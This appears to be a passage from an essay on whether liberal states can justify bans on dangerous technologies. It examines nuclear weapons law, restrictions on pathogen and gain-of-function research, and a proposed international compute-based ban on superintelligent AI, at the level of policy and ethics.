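Still, secrecy sometimes works. In 1940 American physicists withheld papers on nuclear fission from publication, although a government committee had declined to impose controls. Quist thinks the most important of these papers was probably one showing that graphite would make an excellent moderator, the substance that slows neutrons in a reactor and so helps keep the chain reaction going. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and turned to heavy water, but never had enough of it. If they had read the American paper, their programme might have gone differently.

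That secret only had to last a few years, and the people who kept it had agreed to. Their example is a good argument for voluntary restraint and for holding employees of a weapons laboratory to their promise of silence. It is a much weaker argument for silencing a stranger who made no promise and worked from public sources. Warren had a point that a delay can be valuable even if every country will learn the secret eventually. But his injunction delayed the description of the bomb by only about six months, and the government's case drew far more attention to it.

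### How good a precedent is it?

Supporters of other bans like to cite the ban on private nuclear weapons because it works and hardly anybody resents it. Much of this success comes from physics. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope used in bombs, and separating enough of it takes a complicated industrial plant. Plutonium has to be made in a reactor and then separated through difficult chemistry. So the state can ignore uranium in the ground and watch a small number of sites. International inspectors do much the same abroad. But enrichment plants can be hidden. Modern ones are far smaller than those of the 1940s, and Iran kept two secret for a time.

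Nuclear material is also easier to regulate because its users are mostly power companies, hospitals and laboratories, which are few enough to license individually. To regulate dynamite this way, the state would have to license every quarry and a great many farms.

A liberal may object that the state kept the weapon it took away from everybody else. Congress authorized the Commission to make bombs as long as the president consented at least once a year. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the armed forces gained custody of nearly the whole stockpile from the Eisenhower administration onward, though they may not use it without the president's authority. The law sets no rules for how the president may use the weapons, even though it regulates in detail how a hospital may obtain a little radioactive material.

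Liberal states also keep other weapons from private citizens, and most people would rather their government had the bomb than their neighbour did. This answers the complaint that the ban treats citizens unfairly, but not the republican worry about domination, because a president with so much discretion over nuclear weapons can threaten far more people than a private owner could. A state that banned private superintelligence while building its own would face the same objection, and could not answer it by pointing out that nuclear law has the same flaw.

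The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the world's main nuclear agreement, is unequal in a similar way. Under the treaty, which countries began signing in 1968, the five that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons. Every other member promised never to acquire any and to let inspectors check its civilian nuclear material. In return, they were to have access to peaceful nuclear technology, and all parties promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The five still have thousands of warheads, so many of the others feel cheated.

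A country without the bomb could still have good reason to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because its neighbours would be giving up the bomb too. The treaty is also more voluntary than a criminal law. A country can stay out, as India, Pakistan and Israel did, or withdraw on three months' notice, as North Korea announced in 2003 that it would. All four now have nuclear weapons. This freedom makes the treaty easier to justify but less able to stop a determined government from building a bomb. A country may also sign under pressure from a powerful ally, and its consent then does little to justify the treaty.

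Critics also blame American nuclear regulation for the loss of a great deal of clean energy. To illustrate with invented numbers, if heavy licensing delays a reactor by five years, and smoke from the coal plant it would have replaced kills 100 people a year, the delay causes 500 deaths. Regulators seldom get the blame for such deaths, but they certainly would for an accident at a reactor they had approved, so they have an incentive to be too careful. It is hard to tell how much of the lost energy is their fault. Two new reactors in Georgia opened about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate, but their main contractor went bankrupt during construction. Cheap natural gas has also put many companies off building reactors.

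If the critics are even partly right, licensing power stations costs more than any other part of nuclear law, even though it sounds much milder than the ban on bombs. Anyone who proposes a narrow ban with a licensing system around it should count the costs of both the ban and the licensing.

### A checklist for other technologies

Several features made the nuclear ban easier for liberals to tolerate, and other technologies may not share them. The nuclear ban never treated citizens and the state equally, so equal treatment isn't one of these features. A proposed ban that lacks one of them may still be justified, but its supporters need an argument other than the nuclear example on that point.

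1. Private citizens have almost no innocent use for the banned thing. This is true of nuclear bombs and false of dynamite.
2. A single use could do enormous and irreversible harm, so it is too late to punish people afterwards.
3. Nobody can make the thing without some scarce ingredient. The state can then control the ingredient and leave people's homes alone.
4. Production takes large plants or other equipment that is difficult to hide.
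5. The law reaches the dangerous quantity or the finished product and spares most of the useful work nearby. Hospitals and universities could still get nuclear material, though not enough for a bomb.
6. People can tell whether they are breaking the law. The owner of a bomb certainly can, but a writer may not know that his article contains restricted data.
7. The ban still works if the underlying ideas get out. If it depends on keeping them secret, it restricts speech and may fail as soon as one person publishes.
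8. People who lose property receive compensation and can challenge the amount in court.
9. The legislature can loosen part of the law without giving up the rest, as Congress did in 1954 and 1964, when it opened reactors and then fuel to private owners but kept the ban on private bombs.

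## Restricting research: the example of biology

A state can restrict nuclear weapons by controlling scarce uranium and huge factories, but it can't stop people making a dangerous germ this way. Germs multiply by themselves, a modest laboratory can hold them, and most of the people who work with them are trying to prevent disease. To prevent a new germ from being created, the state may have to forbid scientists to study certain things, and liberals dislike that almost as much as censorship.

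### Why liberals protect inquiry

Mill's defence of free discussion in *On Liberty* starts from the fact that people make mistakes. Someone who silences an opinion because he is sure it is false assumes that he can't be wrong. Everyone else then loses the chance to correct an error if the opinion is true, or to understand the truth better by defending it if the opinion is false. Mill thought people could not have been as sure of Newton's physics if nobody had been free to question it. An official who forbids an experiment because he is sure it could teach us nothing useful similarly assumes that his judgment can't be wrong.

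This argument protects opinions better than experiments. Mill also wrote that "no one pretends that actions should be as free as opinions". In his example, a newspaper may print that corn dealers starve the poor, but the state may punish a man who shouts it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. An experiment is an act, and a biology experiment that goes wrong can infect people nearby, whatever the scientist believes.

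Other liberals defend research as part of free expression, since the right to publish findings means little if the state can forbid the research that produces them. Germany's constitution explicitly protects research. In the United States, courts haven't settled whether the First Amendment covers experiments. If it does, judges would probably distinguish between rules on how people do research and rules on what they may learn, much as they let a city ban loudspeakers at midnight but not criticism of the mayor. A rule that flu research must take place in a sealed laboratory restricts how the research is done. A rule against finding out whether a certain virus could spread between people is harder to classify, because it restricts what scientists may learn, but they may have to make the virus to find out.

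The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in the 1990s that Mill's own values set limits to inquiry. He considered research into whether women, or members of some race, are naturally less able than others. Where prejudice is common, he argued, people overrate evidence of lesser ability and act on it, so those who are already worst off suffer if the evidence is misleading. They gain little if the evidence favours them, because the prejudice survives. Kitcher took Mill to value free inquiry largely because it helps people choose and pursue their own idea of a good life, so the same value counts against research that makes this harder for the people with the least freedom.

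Even so, Kitcher opposed a legal ban, because bigots would say that the government was hiding the truth, and more people might believe them. He concluded that scientists have a moral duty not to pursue such questions, but that the state shouldn't enforce it. The harm he had in mind depends on what people believe, whereas a virus can kill people whatever they believe, so the case for legal limits is simpler in virology. His worry about the side effects of a ban still applies, as the American government found when it sued *The Progressive*.

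### Practical objections to forbidding science

In 2009 Gary Marchant, an American law professor, and Lynda Pope described several practical problems with forbidding research by law. One is that legislators write imprecise laws about subjects they don't understand. After scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, legislators in at least 26 American states introduced bills against human cloning, with at least 14 definitions of it. The wording in five states did not cover the technique that had produced Dolly but seemed to make it a crime to have identical twins. A California county that banned genetically modified crops in 2004 defined DNA as a protein.

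Legislators are also slow to correct outdated laws. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals, when people thought such substances were rare. Scientists soon found that perhaps half of all chemicals cause cancer in animals at very high doses, but Congress didn't change the law until 1996.

Nobody can reliably predict what research will lead to. Insulin treatment grew out of a study of digestion in 1889, and genetic engineering grew out of work on obscure bacterial enzymes. Research on a dangerous germ may produce the vaccine against it. If one country forbids the work, scientists can move to another. Politicians may also use a ban for other ends. Nearly everyone in Congress wanted to ban the cloning of babies, but some members held up that ban because they also wanted to ban cloning embryos for medical research. A similar disagreement defeated a proposed ban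 at the United Nations.

Some of these objections are better than others. Legislators could avoid the mistakes in the cloning bills by consulting a biologist. The argument from lucky discoveries would count against every decision not to fund a study, since any study might have led to the next insulin. Doctors developed an early chemotherapy drug from research on mustard gas, but the philosopher Heather Douglas pointed out in a 2022 interview with New Humanist magazine that nobody thinks we needed chemical weapons to get chemotherapy. The prospect of scientists moving abroad is more troubling, because a ban could make a pandemic more likely if they move to a country with careless laboratories.

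Marchant and Pope would still allow legal bans for the most severe and unavoidable risks, as long as the bans were as narrow as possible. Otherwise they prefer codes of conduct, pressure from colleagues and, for some work, limits on publication. But a limit on publication isn't obviously milder than a limit on experiments, since the scientist can do the dangerous work but can't publish it.

### Scientists stop themselves

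In 1974 biologists tried a voluntary halt to some of their own research. They had recently learned to make recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, and to put it into bacteria. Some feared that a modified gut bacterium might escape and spread cancer or antibiotic resistance. In July a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg, who had planned such an experiment himself, asked colleagues around the world to put off certain kinds of work until they understood the danger. No law backed the request, but as far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

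The following February about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They decided to resume most of the work, but the riskier an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be. For many experiments, scientists would also use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. They agreed to keep postponing a few experiments they thought too dangerous for any laboratory they had.

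In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, turned these ideas into guidelines. Following them is a condition of NIH grants (NIH 2026), so an institution that takes no NIH money can ignore them without breaking the terms of any grant. NIH began to relax them within a few years, when the feared accidents hadn't happened, whereas Congress might have taken decades to do the same. *Request for Comment* (NIH 2026) proposes replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards, including natural germs, and remove red tape for low-risk work.

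It is hard to think of a restriction that limits liberty less than the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. Scientists gave up the experiments voluntarily and resumed them once they had better rules. But they also decided how much risk everyone else should run. People living near the laboratories had no say at the Asilomar conference, and its organizers left deliberate misuse largely off the agenda.

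People in Cambridge, Massachusetts, objected in 1976 when Harvard was planning a laboratory for recombinant DNA. In July the city council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier work, which it later extended. It appointed a board of residents, none of whom worked in the field, to hear scientists on both sides. In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards, and in February the council made this law. Unlike the guidelines, the ordinance also bound private companies. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so the halt didn't drive the industry away, and clear rules may even have attracted it.

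The residents had to say whether people like them could accept the danger once somebody had explained it. Some scientists had thought it absurd for amateurs to judge molecular biology, but the residents weren't asked whether the biology was right. A liberal who wants laws to be justified to those who live under them should want to know the residents' answer.

### Bans on purposes, checks on people

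A voluntary pause does not stop people who want to make weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, forbids them to develop, produce or keep germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It therefore allows a laboratory to keep anthrax for vaccine work but not for making weapons.

A ban based on purpose appeals to liberals because it barely restricts honest researchers. It also covers germs that nobody has invented yet, because it doesn't depend on a list. The drawback is that inspectors can't observe purpose, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Defensive research also looks suspicious from outside, since testing a vaccine against a weapon may require a small amount of that weapon.

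The American select-agent rules list several dozen dangerous germs and toxins, and any laboratory that holds one must register. Everyone with access must pass a background check by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). Congress tightened these rules after somebody mailed anthrax to journalists and senators in 2001 and killed five people. It barred whole groups from access, including people convicted of serious crimes, users of illegal drugs, people once committed to a mental institution, and many citizens of countries that the United States accuses of sponsoring terrorism.

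A scientist can look up whether her bacterium is on the list, but a writer had no similar way to check whether something was a nuclear secret. But a law that bars a student because of her nationality punishes her for other people's conduct. Mill would let the state restrict a man who had already been violent when drunk, and the law's categories of barred people are far broader. The checks also miss people with clean records. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, an army scientist whose job gave him access to the bacterium, but he killed himself before he could stand trial.

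### Two prosecutions

In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. Dozens of federal agents arrived. Butler signed a statement that he had accidentally destroyed the vials, but later withdrew it and said the agents had misled him into signing. Prosecutors charged him with 69 crimes. The jury acquitted him of lying about the vials but convicted him on 47 counts. Three concerned a parcel of plague samples he had sent to colleagues in Tanzania without the right permit or label. The other 44 concerned drug-trial payments that had bypassed his university. He went to prison for two years and gave up his medical licence.

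The government's complaint about the parcel was fair, because couriers should be told when they are carrying plague. But the case began when a scientist told his university that something dangerous was missing, and anyone who followed the news could see what happened to him. Laboratories are safer when people report accidents, and people are less likely to report them if they expect to be treated as terrorists.

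Steve Kurtz, an artist in Buffalo, New York, used harmless bacteria in exhibitions about biotechnology. When his wife died of heart failure in May 2004, he called for an ambulance. The crew noticed his laboratory equipment and the police alerted the FBI, whose agents searched the house in protective suits. A grand jury charged Kurtz and Robert Ferrell, a geneticist who had helped him obtain the bacteria, with mail and wire fraud over a $256 order, but didn't charge Kurtz with a weapons offence. The fraud charges carried up to 20 years in prison. Ferrell, who was seriously ill, eventually pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. In April 2008, a judge threw out the case against Kurtz because the indictment didn't describe a crime.

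In both cases investigators looked for bioterrorism, and prosecutors charged people with fraud instead. An official who has sent dozens of agents to a laboratory will be embarrassed to find nothing, and fraud law is broad enough to let him bring a charge. A narrow ban on biological weapons therefore doesn't protect people from overreach if prosecutors can fall back on broader laws. Legislators could at least treat a faulty permit or label as a regulatory matter, with a fine, unless the person knew that it endangered others.

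### The flu papers of 2011

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from one person to another. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, reported making versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The teams wanted to know whether the virus could start a pandemic and which changes to watch for in nature.

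In December a board that advises the American government on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board had no power to forbid publication, but the journals waited. Officials couldn't find a workable way to give the details only to people who needed them. In March 2012 the board reversed itself after seeing revised papers, voting unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both came out in full within three months. The Dutch government had required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his manuscript abroad, as it would for a weapon part.

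In January 2012, flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to such experiments, but it lasted a year. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the American government issued two new policies the month after the halt ended.

By the time anyone asked whether the papers should be published, the viruses already existed and censorship was the only restriction left. If the funders had asked whether the experiments were worth their dangers before paying for them, they could have refused without silencing anyone. That question is also easier to answer than which of a paper's many readers might misuse it.

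### Paying for gain-of-function research

Experiments like these are a form of gain-of-function research, which in this debate means work that makes pathogens more dangerous. In October 2014, after several accidents in its own laboratories, the American government stopped paying for some of it. The pause covered work that might make flu or the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS more harmful or easier to spread through the air. It stopped 21 projects at first, though NIH later let at least ten of them continue. Nobody risked prison, and scientists with private funding could continue, although the government asked them not to.

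Expert estimates of the danger differed by a factor of more than three million. The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a chance of between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 of starting a pandemic. Fouchier answered that it would happen less than once in 33 billion years. The two sides disagreed about whether general accident records are much use for estimating the risk at a laboratory with unusually strict precautions. Supporters said the work would help people prepare for pandemics, but Douglas said in 2022 that she had yet to hear of an actual use in public health.

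In December 2017 the government ended the pause and introduced a special review for funding such experiments. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, two of its advisers thought the rules set out reasonable principles but the review could be stronger.

### What the United States forbids now

A stricter policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. The order, published by the White House as *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), required agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in China, in other "countries of concern" and wherever oversight is inadequate. They also had to suspend federally funded work of this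 kind in the United States until a new policy was ready, which was supposed to take 120 days. Two days after the signing, NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* that it would accept no more applications for such research.

The new policy took more than 14 months. In it, the United States Government (2026) bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if it could seriously harm society. Broadly, the outcomes are making a germ more harmful, helping it defeat immunity or vaccines, helping it resist drugs or avoid detection, making it hardier or easier to spread, changing which hosts or tissues it infects, making its hosts more susceptible, and recreating a germ that has died out. Research that merely might have such a result can still get federal funding, but only after an independent body reviews it. Scientists must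 state in writing whether their project falls under these rules, and the body may check up to a quarter of the statements in which they answer no.

The policy bans only federal funding, so doing the research with money from other sources remains legal. The government admits that it would need a new statute to stop all such work in the country. Universities that receive federal money must still report privately funded projects of this kind. Institutions that receive none are "strongly encouraged" to follow the rules and may lose future funding if they don't. Work done purely on computers remains eligible for federal funding unless it involves foreign institutions or people on a list of concern. The select-agent rules remain in force.

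The penalties are severe for a funding rule. A scientist who breaks it can lose all current federal funding and be barred from more for up to five years, and so can her university. If an experiment unexpectedly produces a forbidden result, she must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. She can also be punished for failing to recognize such a result. Husak thinks people deserve punishment for a risk only if they are highly culpable, so he would surely object if this were a criminal law. Losing a grant is less serious than prison, but five years without federal money would end most careers in biology.

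Many scientists find the policy unclear, although the administration's summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, calls it a "single, clear standard". Lipsitch has long wanted tighter rules, yet he says the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported at the time of the 2025 order that experts considered its wording vague and too broad. The order told officials to define the scope clearly, but the policy repeats the order's seven outcomes almost word for word. The policy adds that an outcome counts as a potential one only if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes barely possible outcomes but still leaves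 much open to dispute.

Vagueness has already disrupted research. About half of the 40 projects that the government paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, nonetheless welcomes the reviews of borderline work because no list could cover everything that biologists may come up with. He is right about lists, but scientists need to know in advance what they may do, and the committee that would tell them doesn't exist yet.

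NIH said in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that suspect projects would stay paused until it issued its own guidance. One passage of the policy gave agencies 120 days to issue guidance, and another gave them 180. The shorter deadline passed on 17 November 2026, and later that month Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a page that tracks such rules, still listed the projects as paused.

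### Banning mirror bacteria before anyone makes them

Many of the molecules of life can take a left-handed or a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, but living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and in December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against making one unless new evidence showed it would be safe. They feared that immune systems would fail to recognize mirror bacteria and that the viruses and other microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check couldn't attack them. The bacteria might then spread through people, animals and plants. The scientists thought it would take at least another decade to make one.

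A ban on creating mirror bacteria would restrict liberty less than most bans. No patient or farmer relies on them, no company would have to close, and the scientists asking for the ban wanted to keep allowing research on single mirror molecules, which may make useful drugs. Several of these scientists had hoped to build mirror cells themselves, so the ban would restrict their own work too. A liberal may find it odd to forbid something that doesn't exist because of harm that nobody has observed, but waiting for an accident would be foolish if the first one could be irreversible.

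It is harder to decide what to forbid short of the finished bacterium. A single mirror component of a cell is a research tool, but a biologist who has built nearly all of them is close to making the bacterium. According to Huxiu, no government has yet banned the research by law, and scientists disagree about whether to do so. A footnote in the American policy of 2026 denies the research federal money by counting the creation of mirror organisms as making a germ more harmful.

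A law could at first restrict only the last step, the creation of a self-reproducing mirror cell, and extend to earlier steps if scientists got close. Supporters of a ban on superintelligent AI may cite such a law as a precedent, but they would be asking people to give up much more.

### How long pauses last

Temporary halts appeal to liberals because they give people time to learn about a danger without making a permanent decision, though the halts tend to last longer than announced.

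| Halt | Who imposed it | Announced length | Actual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientists | Until they had assessed the risks | 7 months for most work |
| Cambridge, 1976 | City council | 3 months | 7 months |
| H5N1 flu, 2012 | Scientists | 60 days | 1 year |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | US government | Until a review was complete | 3 years and 2 months |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2025 | US government | Until a new policy, due in 120 days | Over 18 months by late November 2026 |

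In 1974 and 1976, the people who had to agree on new rules met and agreed on them. Scientists who stop their own work want to start again, so they have a reason to hurry. An official who has suspended someone else's work has much less reason to hurry, because he will get the blame for an accident but not for a drug that arrives two years late. Meanwhile, the scientist whose work is suspended has to pay her staff and keep her animals alive, and if she can't, the pause may end her project as a ban would.

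An automatic end date would also give the official a reason to hurry. Anyone who wanted to prolong the halt would have to argue for it again, and the presumption of liberty already puts the burden on them. But a danger can outlast the date, and it would be reckless to let people make mirror bacteria in 2030 only because a legislature was too busy to renew the ban. For the gravest risks, a legislature could instead commit to voting by a certain date and state publicly what evidence would persuade it to lift the ban. The 2026 policy requires a review at least every four years, but it stays in force if the review is late.

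### Restrictions that liberals can defend

Liberals can most easily defend controls on dangerous acts and materials. A rule that a deadly virus must stay in a secure laboratory leaves everyone free to ask any question about it and to publish the answer. So do checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to build a germ without having a sample. By July 2027, laboratories with NIH grants must buy such DNA only from suppliers that follow the national screening policy, according to Harvard Medical School. Mill supported a similar control on poison, which would have required sellers to record who bought it and why.

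Where making laboratories safer isn't enough, the state should withhold funding before it threatens scientists with prison. A scientist who is wrongly denied funding can look for it elsewhere, which is a much smaller harm than wrongful imprisonment. Withholding funding protects liberty less when the state funds nearly all the research in a field, so scientists need written reasons for a refusal and a way to appeal. It also doesn't restrain privately funded laboratories, where accidents can spread infection just as easily. There, criminal law is defensible for a few precisely described acts. In 2004, Congress made it a crime to make or possess the smallpox virus without authorization, punishable by at least 25 years in prison, and hardly anyone has complained that this holds back science.

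Douglas thinks that any ban on research must be explicit, precise, widely known and open to debate. Her example of getting this wrong is a 1996 law that barred the American public health agency from spending certain funds on promoting gun control. The agency took it as a ban on all research into gun violence until Congress clarified the law in 2018, and two decades of potentially life-saving research were lost. A vague funding rule stopped this research without any threat of prison, so the state can't excuse unclear criteria by pointing out that it is only withholding money.

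Governments should restrict publication only as a last resort. They are most tempted to do so after funding a dangerous experiment, and by then the restrictions may fail, as they did with bird flu research. A government that doubts whether it could allow the results to be published should decide that before the experiment begins.

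## Drafting a ban on superintelligent AI

Nobody could enforce a law that simply banned superintelligent AI. A biologist can check whether her bacterium is on the government's list, but an engineer who starts training an AI system can't know how capable it will become. If it turns out to be superintelligent and hostile, it may be too late to prosecute him. So the drafters have to forbid earlier steps that officials can observe, and most of those steps also have harmless uses.

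Scher and colleagues published the most detailed draft of a ban on superintelligent AI in November 2025, written as an agreement between states. They define superintelligence as AI so much more capable than humans that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Most of their rules, however, concern computation, computer chips and research.

### What the draft forbids

Training an AI system takes an enormous number of simple calculations, called operations. A system trained with more operations is generally more capable, so Scher and colleagues use the total as a rough measure of danger. They would rather limit what the finished system can do, but nobody can predict that reliably. The draft sets the following limits (10²⁴ is a one followed by 24 zeros).

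| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new system | Up to 10²² operations | Free |
| Training a new system | 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval |
| Training a new system | Over 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of a system older than the agreement | Over 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Only in monitored facilities |

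Sixteen H100s, advanced chips designed by Nvidia, cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years for 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues want to leave hobbyists alone without letting anyone train a dangerous system in private. They describe their numbers as guesses.

The limits are strict by today's standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese chatbot model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. People could keep using those models but could not legally train another from scratch on the same scale.

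A company that wanted to train a medium-sized system would have to hand over its code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China would then both have to approve the training in writing at the site. The company could use only techniques on an approved list. This would reverse the presumption of liberty for a branch of engineering, because a new technique would be forbidden until an official added it to the list.

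The draft also restricts research into making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, designing better AI chips, and training AI on small clusters scattered around the world. An international technical body would decide which research to supervise and which to prohibit, and nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Each country would set its own penalties. Scher and colleagues think these may need to be severe, and suggest that governments consider making the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence a crime against humanity.

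The draft treats anyone who breaks the training limits without authorization as having tried to create superintelligence. This should worry anyone who agrees with Husak that people deserve punishment only for harm they are highly culpable for. A student who borrows 16 chips for two weeks to train a translation program, without asking for approval, would break the limit, but she wouldn't be trying to build a machine that could destroy humanity. The assumption is reasonable when inspectors discover that a government has hidden a data centre, but in a criminal trial prosecutors should still have to prove what the student intended.

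### What stays legal, and the admitted costs

People could still use existing AI systems, and companies could still own data centres. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a larger facility and use it remotely, as many businesses already do with rented computers. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would stay legal. The technical body could also allow very large training runs for medicine or self-driving cars.

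Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead in AI and that inspections might leak secrets. They also call restricting research "normally a bad idea". They accept that a government could abuse several parts of the scheme, including its power to gather AI hardware in a few places and to track researchers. They suggest keeping these powers narrow, making their use transparent and sharing control among several countries.

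Supporters of a ban mainly reply that the alternative is worse. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This is a good reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it won't persuade someone who thinks superintelligence is far off or impossible, because she expects only ordinary competition between software companies if there is no ban.

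The head of the technical body could widen the ban at once if he judged that waiting would be dangerous. He could lower the limits on training or cluster size, or extend the research ban. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China, the first two members of the governing council, both approved it. Even so, an official whom neither an engineer in Brazil nor his government had chosen could make the engineer's work illegal overnight. Pettit would call that domination unless the engineer had some share in controlling the official.

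### Comparing the draft with the nuclear ban

The ban on private nuclear weapons had nine features that made it easier for liberals to tolerate. The draft has some of them.

1. **Few innocent uses.** Hardly anyone wants a machine that could destroy humanity, but many people want the cures it might discover. The draft also forbids large training runs in general, and most of those have innocent purposes.
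2. **Irreversible harm.** If the people who fear superintelligence are right, this applies even more strongly than it does to a bomb. But nuclear bombs have destroyed two cities, and nobody has ever observed a superintelligence.
3. **A scarce ingredient.** Advanced chips play the part of enriched uranium. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Unlike enriched uranium, though, these chips are already in ordinary commercial use around the world.
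4. **Plants that are hard to hide.** Intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips, and probably one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about 1,000 and expect trouble below 100, yet their limit is 16.
5. **Useful work nearby stays legal.** This is partly true. A hospital can keep its diagnostic software, but a company can't train a better general-purpose assistant on the scale of today's leading models.
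6. **People know when they are breaking the law.** An engineer can count operations and chips. A researcher may not know whether a new method would "significantly increase" an AI system's abilities until she has tried it. She could ask the technical body, which could also change the definition.
7. **The ban survives if ideas get out.** It doesn't. Someone who learns how a nuclear bomb works still needs as much plutonium as before, but someone who learns a better training method needs fewer chips.
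8. **Compensation and courts.** The American government could take chips under its existing power to buy private property compulsorily, which requires compensation. Researchers lose their work rather than property. For them, Scher and colleagues mention a programme that employed former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful research.
9. **The legislature can loosen part of the law.** Congress opened nuclear reactors to private companies by itself in 1954. Under the draft, it couldn't permit larger training runs unless China agreed.

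The draft improves on nuclear law in one respect, because it would ban governments as well as citizens from building a superintelligence. However, the two countries that now lead in AI would have far more say over the rules than anyone else.

### Would a ban add much to state power?

At the start of their proposal, Scher and colleagues cite Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A page on the book's website, *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, responds to the liberal worry. It argues that governments already regulate an enormous number of things and ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, so one more ban would make little difference to their power. It adds that nuclear arms treaties didn't lead to totalitarianism. The page doesn't recommend banning technologies lightly, but argues that superintelligence meets any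 reasonable standard for a ban.

A liberal assessing a new ban needs to know what officials must do to enforce it, because the number of existing bans is a poor guide to how much power the new one gives the state. A ban on private tanks requires very little enforcement, because tanks are large and few people want one. A ban on a kind of mathematics would require much more, even in a state that already had thousands of bans.

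The website's better argument is that an AI ban needn't be invasive today, because building an advanced system takes huge numbers of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity. On this view, the ban would intrude on ordinary people no more than nuclear controls do. But the argument holds only if the ban comes early. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that if research continues, people might be able to do meaningful AI development on a consumer laptop in ten years. A government enforcing the ban would then have to police what people did on their laptops.

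The ban has to stop the research that would make laptops sufficient to build superintelligent AI, and that is itself a large addition to state power. So although a liberal might want to impose the ban soon, while it is still fairly mild, acting early is not enough to keep it mild.

### Why the ban has to widen

Suppose training a system with some dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations today. This would take about 200 years on 16 H100s, the most anyone could keep unmonitored. But researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the number falls threefold each year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) reports estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. The table shows how many operations the same ability would require later, and how long they would take on those 16 chips.

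| | Threefold fall each year | Sixfold fall each year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ (200 years) | 10²⁶ (200 years) |
| After 3 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ (7 years) | 4.6 × 10²³ (11 months) |
| After 5 years | 4 × 10²³ (10 months) | 1.3 × 10²² (9 days) |

After five years at the threefold rate, the training is well below the size that the draft bans outright. At the sixfold rate, it is barely large enough to need approval. Even at the slower rate, governments would have to cut the permitted cluster from 16 chips to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years to maintain the same protection. After three years, one chip would be too many. Police would then be looking for single chips that fit in a suitcase. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025.

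These trends may not continue. Researchers might improve their methods more slowly if nobody could test them in large training runs. But progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, cut the operations needed about sevenfold, as much as roughly two years of ordinary progress would.

A government that doesn't want to search homes for chips has to slow AI research, or its ban will fail. Scher and colleagues argue for restricting research largely because monitoring consumer computers might not be possible and would certainly not be morally desirable. Restricting research would also affect far fewer people. They count about 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies and about 70,000 people who attend the top conferences, whereas billions of people own a computer. But it would take away free inquiry, which liberals value much more than owning a powerful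 chip. A mistaken belief that a field of research is too dangerous would be especially hard to correct if nobody could legally work in the field.

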